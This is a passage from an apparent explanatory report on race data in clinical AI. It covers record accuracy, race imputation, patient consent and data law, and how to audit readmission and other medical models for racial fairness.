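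Parents confirmed at least 97% of "Black" entries in every system. The more common error was failing to record Black children as Black. Of the 265 Black children in system B, 38 were recorded as "other", 22 had no race on record and 16 were recorded as White. Entries of "other" were unreliable, as parents confirmed only 24–36% of them.

Records are least accurate for people with more than one race or ethnicity. In Kansas City, caregivers reported more than one for 150 of 561 children, but the records did so for only 63. Caregivers described 42 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, always with another race or ethnicity, while the records listed six. An audit based on those records could provide almost no information about how a model performs for Native children.

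Results for other patients vary widely. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found that recorded race differed from self-reported race for 13% of 117 patients at an academic medical center. An older study by Klinger and colleagues, cited in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, found that records identified 71% of Black patients and 84% of Hispanic patients. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a New York City health system where 58% of 2.5 million patients had no race or ethnicity on record. These studies used different categories and definitions of a match, so they don't give a national error rate, but they do show that a hospital can't assume its records are as good as another's.

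Self-report is the best standard available, but even family members can describe the same person's race differently. In Kansas City, 96 teenagers described their own race or ethnicity, and for 18 of them a caregiver gave a different answer, usually a more general or more precise one.

### What mislabeling does to an audit

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and that a fifth of the people recorded as B belong to A. Among 100 people recorded as B who have the condition, the model flags 56 of the 80 who belong to B and 18 of the 20 who belong to A, so an auditor measures a sensitivity of 74% for B. If everyone recorded as A belongs there, the measured gap is 16 points instead of 20. Under a hospital contract that required the vendor to fix any gap above 18 points, the vendor would not have to act.

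With two groups, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (a + b − 1), where a and b are the shares of people recorded as A and B who really belong to those groups. Here that is 20 × (1 + 0.8 − 1) = 16. If, in addition, a tenth of the people recorded as A were really B, the measured gap would shrink to 14. Random mislabeling always makes the groups look more alike, so a race-based model trained on mislabeled records will tend to learn too small a difference between them.

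The Michigan data suggest how large this effect might be. In system C, parents did not confirm a fifth of the "White" entries, though only some of those children were Black. If we count only Black and white children and assume the same error rates among patients with the condition, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 18. So errors like these would not hide a large difference between Black and white patients. But the audit may be impossible for smaller groups. System A recorded 33 of its 51 Middle Eastern children as White, so most of them would be counted in the majority's results.

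The formula also assumes that mislabeled patients are otherwise like the rest of their group, which may not be true. Suppose 100 Black patients have the condition and the model flags 70 of them, a sensitivity of 70%. The records correctly identify 70 of the 100 as Black and don't label anyone else as Black. The other 30 came through a busy emergency room, where a clerk guessed their race and doctors recorded little history, and the model flags only 15 of them. An auditor would therefore find 55 flagged among the 70 correctly recorded patients and calculate a sensitivity of 79%, nine points too high.

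Errors in race records can bias results in either direction, and the effect can vary by hospital. In Florida, misrecorded race made little difference to most groups' statewide rates of severe childbirth complications, according to *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*. But it inflated the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women, and at individual hospitals it appeared to cause underestimates, especially for Hispanic women.

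Bad race labels can also produce a fairness warning that nobody can act on. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study of four models that predicted readmission after colorectal cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. The models failed the researchers' fairness test only for the "Other" group, which made up under 6% of the patients. That group may have included people whose race was misrecorded, so the hospital would not know whose care to improve.

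### Filling the gaps from names and addresses

When race is missing, analysts often impute it, or estimate it from other information. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census tables to find how common a person's surname is in each racial group and what share of their neighborhood belongs to each group. Multiplying these two figures for each group, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the probability that the person belongs to that group.

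Suppose one in 1,000 Black people and one in 4,000 white people have a certain surname, and a patient with that name lives in a neighborhood that is 20% Black and 80% white. Multiplying each group's share of the neighborhood by the name's frequency in that group gives 0.2 × 0.001 and 0.8 × 0.00025, which are equal, so the patient has a 50% chance of being Black. In a neighborhood that is 60% Black and 40% white, the chance would be 86%. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), someone named Diaz in one ZIP code has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white.

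These are probabilities, so an analyst who labels every such Diaz "Hispanic" will be wrong about one in five of them. The tables also have errors, because the census often undercounts minority groups and its surname files leave out many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). BISG also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. That is doubtful for a category like Asian, since Vietnamese and Korean Americans have different surnames and often live in different places. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) uses voter files, which show where particular surnames are common, to reduce this error.

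The errors may also be related to the outcome, which is a more serious problem for audits. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so BISG relies heavily on address to tell them apart. It will therefore give a Black patient in a mostly white suburb a low probability of being Black. If such patients also have better access to care and fuller records, the audit will mostly measure how the model treats Black patients in segregated neighborhoods. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) propose a correction in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and place who are alike in other recorded ways. That is plausible for many medical outcomes, but an auditor can't verify it without knowing patients' race.

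Imputed race is still useful for rough estimates across thousands of patients, but it is a poor input for a race-based model, which would adjust one person's care partly based on their address.

The census tables may also go out of date. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, though every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form. The proposal drew nearly 150,000 comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The bureau could use government records and smaller surveys instead, but it has not explained how it would produce detailed counts by race, according to Contreras's *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (2026). Without a good substitute, analysts in the 2030s would still be imputing race from 2020 neighborhood data.

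### What a provenance record should contain

A buyer or auditor can allow for these errors only if someone has written down where the data came from. One established format is the datasheet, a standard document that accompanies a dataset and describes its contents, origin and limits. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for clinical text. It covers how the hospital obtained patients' demographic details (self-report, administrative records or inference) and whether missing details follow a pattern. It also distinguishes a field that doesn't exist on a form from one that staff left blank. A separate log records each step from extraction to training, with a digital fingerprint of each file, so an outsider can check the process without seeing patients' notes.

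More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024. The recommendations call for those who assemble health datasets to document who is in them, who is missing and what biases are known, and for those who use the data to look for groups that a model might harm and test how well it performs for them. This division makes sense because hospitals know how their clerks collected race and developers know what the model does with it. The recommendations are meant to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist, so an organization can endorse them without meeting any particular standard.

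Tsalidis and colleagues propose the narrower step of labeling medical AI software with the source of its race data. Developers would either describe how the data were collected or state that they don't know and can't vouch for the data's quality. For each dataset they used, they would have to make reasonable efforts to find out how the data were collected and to disclose any imputed data.

Taken together, and given the errors described above, a useful record of the race field would include:

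- who supplied the answer (patient, relative, clerk or algorithm), and the share from each;
- the exact question and options, with the dates they were in use;
- the share of patients recorded as blank, declined or "other", at each site;
- how the developer merged categories and handled people of several races;
- the method used to impute missing entries, and how many entries it filled;
- the results of a recent comparison with patients' own answers, by group.

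It should also note what permission covers the data's use.

### Would a label change anything?

The last item on that list matters most, but the proposed label doesn't require it. All three Michigan systems had a process for recording race at registration and verifying it at check-in, but none had checked how regularly staff followed it. Each could have truthfully described that process on a label, even system B, where the broad racial category was wrong or missing for 21% of the children.

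Tsalidis and colleagues write that a developer could add the label "at minimal time cost". This is true if the developer just pastes in a statement that the collection method is unknown. Finding out how a dozen hospitals collected race over ten years is much more work, and for old data it may be impossible. Admitting ignorance is therefore the easier option, and the label's proposers expect many developers to choose it at first.

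Hospitals can measure the accuracy of their race records with manageable effort. The Michigan researchers used a one-time paper form, and fewer than 5% of the parents they approached declined. The Kansas City study needed three surveyors and four months. With about 200 randomly chosen patients from a group, a hospital could estimate the accuracy of that group's records to within about six percentage points, though it would need to oversample small groups. Fixing the records takes more work, because hospitals have to train everyone who collects or handles the data, and Tsalidis and colleagues knew of no public training program for this.

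It is also unclear who would check the statement. A digital fingerprint proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that its descriptions of patients are correct. The developer has to trust the hospitals, and a buyer has to trust the developer. Journal editors could require the statement before publishing a study, but many commercial models never appear in one. Regulators already require demographic reporting for cleared devices and 31 source attributes for certified record software. They could ask for evidence as part of either requirement, but neither covers every model. The buyer is probably in the best position to check, since it can make the evidence a condition of the contract and survey its own patients.

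Tsalidis and colleagues predict that buyers will come to prefer models with well-documented race data. They offer no evidence for this, and it seems unlikely while most developers admit they don't know how race was recorded and hospitals have no better-documented model to choose. A label would do more if it had consequences. For instance, a hospital could refuse to use a race-based model if its developer doesn't know how race was recorded, and accept a fairness audit of any model only if the auditor had asked a sample of patients directly about their race.

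### What synthetic data can add

Synthetic data are computer-generated records, often made by imitating patterns in real ones. They can let developers share and test software without exposing patients' files. Imanov and colleagues demonstrated their documentation system on 498,000 synthetic clinical notes, but they caution that developers should validate a model on real clinical data before anyone uses it.

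Artificial patients are also useful for testing an audit, because their creator knows the right answer. An auditor can generate 10,000 of them with a 20-point gap in sensitivity between two groups, mislabel a fifth of one group, and check whether the audit recovers that gap.

Synthetic records can't show which real patients a hospital has mislabeled. A generator trained on flawed records will reproduce the flaws, including any link between race and missing history. It also can't add information that the records lack. In the sample from Michigan's system A, only ten children were recorded as Middle Eastern, while 33 other Middle Eastern children were recorded as White. A generator trained on those records could produce thousands of artificial Middle Eastern children from the ten, and it would treat the 33 as examples of White children. Correcting those 33 entries requires asking the children's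 parents.

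## Do patients consent to this use of their data, and what can consent achieve?

Most patients whose records train a clinical model never agreed to it, and US law seldom requires anyone to ask them. Hospitals create records to treat people, so training a model on them is a secondary use. The main national privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), binds most health-care providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. It requires a patient's written authorization for many secondary uses, but its exceptions cover most model-building. It also treats nearly all health information alike. Even genetic data get no extra protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), and neither does race.

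### How records reach developers without consent

A hospital can de-identify the records, which takes them outside the rule. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* describes the two accepted methods. Either an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and medical record numbers, and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Race is not one of the 18, so a developer can buy a large set of records with the race field intact, and nobody has to tell the patients.

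De-identification makes some fairness work harder. Once names and most address details are removed, the developer can't use them to fill in missing race entries. Both de-identification methods also leave some risk of identification, according to the official guidance as reported in JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*. The risk is highest for people who stand out, such as a state's only Native Hawaiian patient with a rare cancer. An expert may reduce it by folding small groups into "other", which protects those patients' privacy but prevents anyone from checking how the model works for them.

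Researchers who need identifiable records can ask an institutional review board (a committee that reviews research on people) or a privacy board to waive patient authorization. HHS lists three criteria for a waiver. The use must pose no more than minimal risk to privacy, with a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible. The research must be impracticable without the waiver, and it must be impracticable without the information. A study of 50,000 former patients, many of whom have moved or died, will often be impracticable without a waiver.

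The Common Rule separately requires consent for federally funded research. LSUHSC's *Guidance on Waivers of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*, written for researchers at a Louisiana university, tells those reviewing old charts to request both waivers. The consent waiver adds the condition that it must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. But since 2019 the Common Rule has exempted much research on existing records that HIPAA already regulates. The rule also tells boards not to count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a research risk. A board can therefore approve the training of a race-based model without considering how the model will affect Black patients.

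A hospital does not have to go to the board if it shares a limited data set, which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates and ZIP codes. The recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in the data.

The hospital with the readmission model would probably need none of these permissions. HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable records for its own "health care operations", which include assessing and improving its care. Building the model to decide which patients the nurses should phone counts as operations, so neither a board nor the patients have to approve it. Building the same model from the same records for a scientific study counts as research, because the study is designed to produce generalizable knowledge. The distinction is hard to enforce, because a hospital can build a model for operations and later find that it has something worth publishing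 or selling. A contractor can also train the model on the hospital's behalf and, if the contract allows it, de-identify the records and keep them for its own products.

Patients have little chance of finding out afterwards whether their data were used. They can ask for a list of certain disclosures from the past six years, but the list need not include limited data sets, de-identified data or uses for operations. For research under a waiver that involves at least 50 records, HHS allows the hospital to answer with a list of every study that may have included the patient.

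### What the November 2026 rule changes

HHS published a revision of the HIPAA privacy rule on November 19, 2026. It takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and hospitals have until July 2027 to comply. The revision appears to leave all these routes open. Its stated aims are to make it easier to coordinate care and for patients to access their own records. HHS's page on research, last reviewed on December 2, still lists the same exceptions.

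Some of the changes matter indirectly. Hospitals will have to answer a request for records within 15 days instead of 30 (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*), which could help patients spot a wrong race entry and ask for a correction. Hospitals will also be able to send records to social services and community organizations without the patient's authorization, to coordinate an individual's care. This provision doesn't permit model training, but many of those organizations are outside HIPAA, so the rule won't control what they do with the records.

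The rule also ends the form that patients sign to acknowledge receiving a privacy notice, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, an investor newsletter. Some patients may have mistaken that signature for consent, but a hospital could use their records whether or not they signed.

### Europe's opt-out

The European Union also lets developers use records without asking each patient, but it gives patients a right to refuse. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for approved secondary uses, including training and testing algorithms. This requirement will apply to most types of data from March 2029. A developer applies to a national body for a permit, then works on records without names in a secure computer system.

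Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. American patients can ask a hospital not to use their records for its operations, but the hospital can generally refuse.

The European right to opt out has limits. An opt-out doesn't affect permits that the national body has already granted, so developers already training a model under a permit can keep using the patient's record. A country can also pass a law that overrides opt-outs for certain public-interest work by public bodies. The regulation doesn't require countries to let people choose between uses, so someone who objects only to race-based models may have to withdraw from cancer research too. Many European health systems don't record race, which would make it hard to tell whether minority patients were opting out more often.

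### Three disputes

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. Between 1990 and 1994, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from more than 200 of them. Members understood that the project was about diabetes, but the consent form gave its purpose as studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The researchers and their colleagues later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research suggested that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, while the tribe's own tradition is that they originated in the canyon.

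A tribal member, Carletta Tilousi, learned of these studies in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe barred the university's researchers from its land and sued. Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the work, maintained that the members had agreed to wider research. In 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood. No court decided whether the form covered the studies.

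Removing names from the samples would not have prevented this. Findings about inbreeding or origins concern the whole tribe, including members who never gave blood. A race-based model likewise applies patterns from some Black patients' data to all Black patients.

The second dispute began in 2015, when the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that warns clinicians of sudden kidney injury. The trust relied on implied consent, the idea that patients agree to let the people who care for them share their records. But most of these patients did not have a kidney injury, and DeepMind was using their records to test the app. The health service's independent adviser on patient data concluded that this testing was not direct care.

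In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected this use. It did not fine the trust or order it to stop using Streams, but it required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the work and commission an audit. The regulator closed the matter in 2019. A lawsuit on behalf of all 1.6 million patients failed in the Court of Appeal in 2024 because the claimant could not show that every patient had a viable claim. Streams used a standard NHS formula, not an AI model, so the case was about who may hold patient records and why.

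Foresight, by contrast, was an AI model from the start. In May 2025 its developers, at two London universities, announced that they were training it to predict what would happen next to a patient, using de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The records stayed inside a secure NHS system. The developers argued that covering nearly the whole population would help the model represent minority groups and rare diseases. The data excluded people who had already told their family doctor not to share their records, but nobody could opt out of this project in particular.

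The project used family doctors' records the NHS had gathered for research on COVID-19. Two bodies that represent those doctors complained that nobody had told them the records would train an AI model, and questioned whether the permission covered this use. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while it looked into the complaint. The pause did not settle whether the training was lawful. The doctors were objecting to the change of purpose, not to the security of the system.

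### What patients want

Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, asked American patients from these groups about the use of their records in AI. Of the 230 people who enrolled, 199 completed the survey. About 70% trusted the health system to treat their medical information with respect, and 64% were comfortable with its use to build AI tools, but 91% wanted to be notified of such use and 83% thought they should be paid.

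These figures probably overstate how comfortable minority patients are. The researchers recruited through an academic medical center and a research database, so many respondents already had some connection to research. About 74% had at least a bachelor's degree. Trust also varied with income, and the researchers suggest that poorer patients, who face more obstacles to care, may trust the system less.

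The results also can't represent each group in the title, because only nine respondents were Latino and four were American Indian or Alaska Native. Just over half were Black and 29% were Asian. The survey had no white comparison group, so it can't show that minority patients are less comfortable than others. The demand for notification, which American law does least to meet, is the firmest result, since even a badly skewed sample is unlikely to produce 91% by accident.

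### When the people with most reason for distrust opt out

Letting patients refuse the use of their data may make a model worse for those who refuse. Suppose the hospital's records cover 8,000 white and 2,000 Black heart-failure patients, and it lets them opt out of model training. If 5% of the white patients and 15% of the Black patients opt out, the Black share of the records falls only from 20% to about 18%. The bigger problem is that the patients who opt out may differ from those who stay.

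Suppose 500 of the Black patients have had bad experiences at the hospital, and 30% of them return within a month of going home, compared with 15% of the other 1,500. The rate for all 2,000 Black patients is then about 19%. If all 300 who opt out are among those 500, the rate for those who remain is about 17%. A race-based model trained on the remaining records would underestimate Black patients' risk by about two points on average, and some who needed a call would fall below the hospital's 15% cutoff.

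Reweighting can't repair this, because it would restore Black patients' 20% share of the data but leave the rate at 17%. An audit on the same records wouldn't detect the error, because it would be missing the same patients. Opting out of training also doesn't exempt the 300 patients from the model, which will still score them when they next go home from the hospital.

It is less certain that distrust leads to more refusals. In 2006, David Wendler and colleagues reviewed 20 studies covering more than 70,000 people and found that minority groups were about as willing as white people to join health research when invited. This suggests that much of their underrepresentation in research comes from researchers' failure to invite them. But agreeing to a researcher's invitation is different from leaving one's record in a system run by an institution one distrusts. In a 2009 review of 17 studies of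 medical-records research, Michelle Kho and colleagues found that people who consented often differed from those who didn't, though in no consistent direction. A hospital therefore can't assume that opt-outs won't bias its data, and it can't correct for them with a standard formula.

Hospitals could get the most complete data by using everyone's records, as Foresight nearly did, but this would place the greatest burden on people who have been harmed before and give them no way to object. It also wouldn't guarantee that the resulting model would help them. The old kidney equations disadvantaged Black patients even though the studies behind them included Black participants.

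### Other ways to give permission

Broad consent asks patients to approve a range of future studies in advance. According to HHS, HIPAA allows this if the form describes the research well enough that the patient could reasonably expect the later use, and the authorization need not expire. Broad consent suits a biobank, where people come to donate samples and have time to read. It has two weaknesses for a model built from routine records. It can't cover the years of records the hospital already has unless someone contacts those patients. And a Black patient who reads "research to improve care" on a form would not learn that a model may change her estimates because she is Black. The hospital could add this to the form, but it often won't know it when she signs. The Havasupai form was also broad, and the two sides fought over its breadth.

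Dynamic consent lets patients change their choices over time, usually through a website or app. It is one of the proposals in the research reviewed in *Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine* (Bender, Faraj and Bhardwaj, 2025). Many of the researchers it covers doubted that existing forms of consent were adequate when developers keep reusing patients' data. An app could provide the notification that nearly everyone in the 2025 survey wanted. It could also ask about race-based models separately, which might keep some patients in the data who would otherwise refuse everything. But patients who lack internet access or don't read English well would be less likely to use it, so their records would follow the hospital's default. Withdrawal also has little effect on a finished model. One record has a tiny influence on a formula fitted to thousands of people, and deleting it from the files doesn't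 remove that influence unless the developer retrains the model.

Both methods leave the decision to individuals, although a race-based model generalizes about a group. Under community consent, a body that represents the group decides instead. This works best where such a body exists and people accept its authority. The Navajo Nation, for example, has its own research review board and has barred genetic research on its land since 2002. Black patients in Chicago have no equivalent body. The race field groups the descendants of enslaved Americans with recent immigrants from Nigeria and Haiti, and no church, charity or advisory board can consent for all of them. A community board can still advise, and its members may notice problems that developers miss, but the hospital chooses who sits on it and can usually ignore its advice.

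Indigenous data sovereignty goes further than consent. It is the principle that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures, including data that others hold. In 2019 an international group of Indigenous scholars and data specialists published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to put it into practice. The group was responding to the open data movement, which had focused on making data easy to find and reuse and paid little attention to who benefits.

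The first of these principles would usefully require a developer who wants an "American Indian" term in a model to show that it improves care for Native patients, which is difficult when the data include only 50 of them. Authority to control is harder to apply to routine records. The United States recognizes more than 570 tribes, most Native people live outside reservations, and an ordinary hospital's record may not name a patient's tribe, in which case the hospital can't tell which government to ask. Once the hospital removes names and pools its records with those of other hospitals, a tribe may never learn that its members are included.

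HIPAA does not require a tribe's approval for any of this. HHS scheduled a 90-minute online meeting with tribes in February 2026 about its proposed changes to the privacy rule, according to its *Tribal Consultation on Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*. That gave tribes a chance to comment but no power to refuse on their members' behalf. Tribal sovereignty has more force where a tribe runs its own clinics and can write its conditions into contracts with developers.

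A data trust gives control of data to trustees who have a legal duty to act for the people in it. For a race-based model built from routine records, this may be the most promising of these ideas because it doesn't depend on thousands of people refusing one by one. Nearly everyone's records could stay in, and the trustees could reject a model, charge for access or require a test of its errors in each racial group. If the model later did harm, they could withdraw permission to use the data for the next version. However, few data trusts have managed health records on a large scale, so there is little evidence that they work. Patients would also need a say in choosing the trustees, or they would just have another institution to take on trust. And a hospital that can lawfully sell de-identified records has little reason to give trustees control over them.

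A hospital could try a modest version without changing the law. It could publish a list of the models that use its patients' records, state which take race as an input, and give a panel of patients the power to stop the use of any model on the list. The panel could also ask for things that individual consent can't provide, such as evidence that a model works for patients like those who opted out. To get that evidence, the hospital would have to invite some of the patients who opted out to join a separate test and accept that they might say no.

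## How is a model checked for racial fairness before it is used?

Showing that a model works for a particular group of patients usually requires a fairness audit, a structured test of whether the model's errors and effects differ between groups. For the invented hospital's readmission model, an auditor would run the model on the records of past patients who were not in the training data and compare its estimates with what happened. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to compare and how large a difference to accept.

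### What the model decides

An auditor should start by writing down what staff will do with the model's estimate. Here, nurses phone every patient whose estimate is above the 15% cutoff. A false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes, but a missed patient goes without help, so this audit should concentrate on missed patients.

For other models, it is less obvious whether missed patients or false alarms do more harm. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, used national records from 2015 to 2019 to predict which outpatients would drop out of medication treatment for opioid addiction. Their models overestimated the likelihood of dropping out for Black patients. This error gives some Black patients help they didn't need if a clinic responds to a high score by offering transport or a peer coach, but it burdens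 them if the clinic supervises their doses more often. Wang and colleagues therefore compared both missed patients and false alarms across groups.

### Does the model predict the right thing?

Developers train a model to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. If the label is a poor measure of what the hospital cares about, the model can pass every later test and still be unfair. In the best-known case, hospitals chose people for extra care using a commercial tool that predicted patients' costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, examined this tool. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper for data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

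Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial tool works, but Obermeyer's team had one tool's inputs and scores, as well as the patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for a program that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45% for it.

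The researchers then compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, anemia and kidney function. Yet the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients.

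Two common checks would have missed this. The tool would have passed a test against its own label, cost. A count of who was selected would have made the tool appear to favor Black patients, who made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the patients it automatically selected.

The team trained three new models on the same hospital's data, again without race, to see how much the label mattered. The table shows which patients each model put in its top 3%.

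| Label the model was trained on | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs they accounted for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from cost to health nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The model became somewhat worse at identifying expensive patients but better at identifying sick ones.

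The paper's most quoted estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't known when a model makes its predictions, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

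Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The tool's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a later version.

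These results describe how one tool worked more than a decade ago. New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold it, to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it. Optum doesn't appear to have published a full evaluation of the revised version in hospitals. In 2021 Obermeyer and others published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organizations checking their own models for the same fault.

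The invented hospital's model could easily have this fault, because its label counts only returns to the same hospital. Suppose 100 Black patients return to some hospital within the month, 70 of them to this one and 30 to another. The model flags 56 of the 70 but only 12 of the 30, because it has learned to treat patients like those 30 as successes. An audit based on the hospital's own records would show a sensitivity of 80%, when the true figure is 68%. The auditor would need insurance claims or statewide records to find the other 30.

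### Measures that cannot all be equal

Once the label is sound, the auditor can sort patients by whether the model flagged them and whether they had the outcome. True positives (TP) are flagged patients who returned, and false positives (FP) are flagged patients who didn't. False negatives (FN) returned without a flag, and true negatives (TN) had neither a flag nor a return. The usual measures for each group are:

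- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of returning patients whom the model flags;
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-returning patients whom it flags;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged patients who return;
- calibration, the match between estimated and actual risk, which holds if P(returns | estimated risk = r, group = g) = r for every risk r and group g.

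A model usually cannot perform equally for two groups on every fairness measure at once when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome is more common in one than in the other.

A model can be equally sensitive and precise for two groups and still give one of them more false alarms. For example, a model might have a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 50% in two groups of 1,000 patients, where 100 patients return in group A and 200 in group B. In group A it correctly flags 60 patients. Half of its flags are wrong, so it also flags 60 of the 900 who don't return, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In group B it correctly flags 120 and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 who don't return, a rate of 15%. Among patients who don't return, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

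With a base rate of b, the general relationship is:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × b / (1 − b)

If sensitivity and precision are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do, or if the model produces no false positives. Cutting group B's false positive rate to 6.7% while keeping its sensitivity at 60% would raise its precision to 69%, so a flag would be more likely to be correct in group B than in the other group.

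This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Alexandra Chouldechova and a team led by Jon Kleinberg then proved that a score cannot in general satisfy both standards. A paper in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader adds that neither standard detects bias in the recorded outcome, such as when police are quicker to report one group's violations.

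Fairness is still possible within these mathematical limits, but someone has to choose which measures to prioritize. For the nurses' calls, the most important are sensitivity and calibration near the 15% cutoff, where a small error can change who gets a call. If a flag led to an invasive test, the false positive rate would matter much more.

### How many patients an audit needs

The auditor should choose which groups to compare before seeing any results. These groups should include patients with no race on record, who may get worse care than others, and combined groups such as Black women if there are enough patients. Imputing missing race data adds patients to the count but also introduces errors.

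Small groups are the main obstacle to checking a model for racial fairness. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients in the group had the outcome. If that number is n and the measured sensitivity is s, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). At a sensitivity of 80%, the margin is about 11 percentage points with 50 such patients and about 2.5 with 1,000. A measured sensitivity of 80% among 50 Native American patients who had the outcome is therefore compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 69% to 91%.

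If one patient in ten returns, an auditor needs 500 patients from a racial group to find 50 who did. If the group makes up 1% of the hospital's patients, that takes 50,000 records. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many. One hospital often can't do this alone, so it may have to pool data with others or report that it doesn't know how well the model works for that group. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is not evidence that the model works equally well for each group.

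Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who compares six groups on four measures makes 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm even if the model treats everyone equally. Choosing one main measure in advance reduces this risk, as does using a stricter threshold when there are many tests.

### What gap to accept, and what to write down

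There is no general rule for how large a gap is tolerable in a clinical model. Auditors sometimes borrow the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. This rule works badly in medicine. If it is applied to sensitivity, a model with a sensitivity of 80% for white patients and 64% for Black patients just passes, though it misses 20% of the white patients who needed a call and 36% of the Black patients who did. On Obermeyer's figures, the rule would have indicated bias against white patients, because the tool selected them at about 63% of the rate for Black patients.

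A hospital can set a more meaningful limit by counting how many patients a gap would affect. If 200 of its Black patients return each year, a five-point gap in sensitivity means ten more of them go without a call than if the model worked equally well for them. The hospital should set the limit before the audit, then check whether the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls within it. Even if the measured gap is zero, showing that the true gap is under five points takes about 500 returning patients in each group. The audit therefore needs a third result, besides pass and fail, for when there isn't enough data to tell whether the gap is within the limit.

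The auditor should also report each group's actual rates, because a developer can close a gap between groups by making the model worse for the group it served better, without improving it for anyone.

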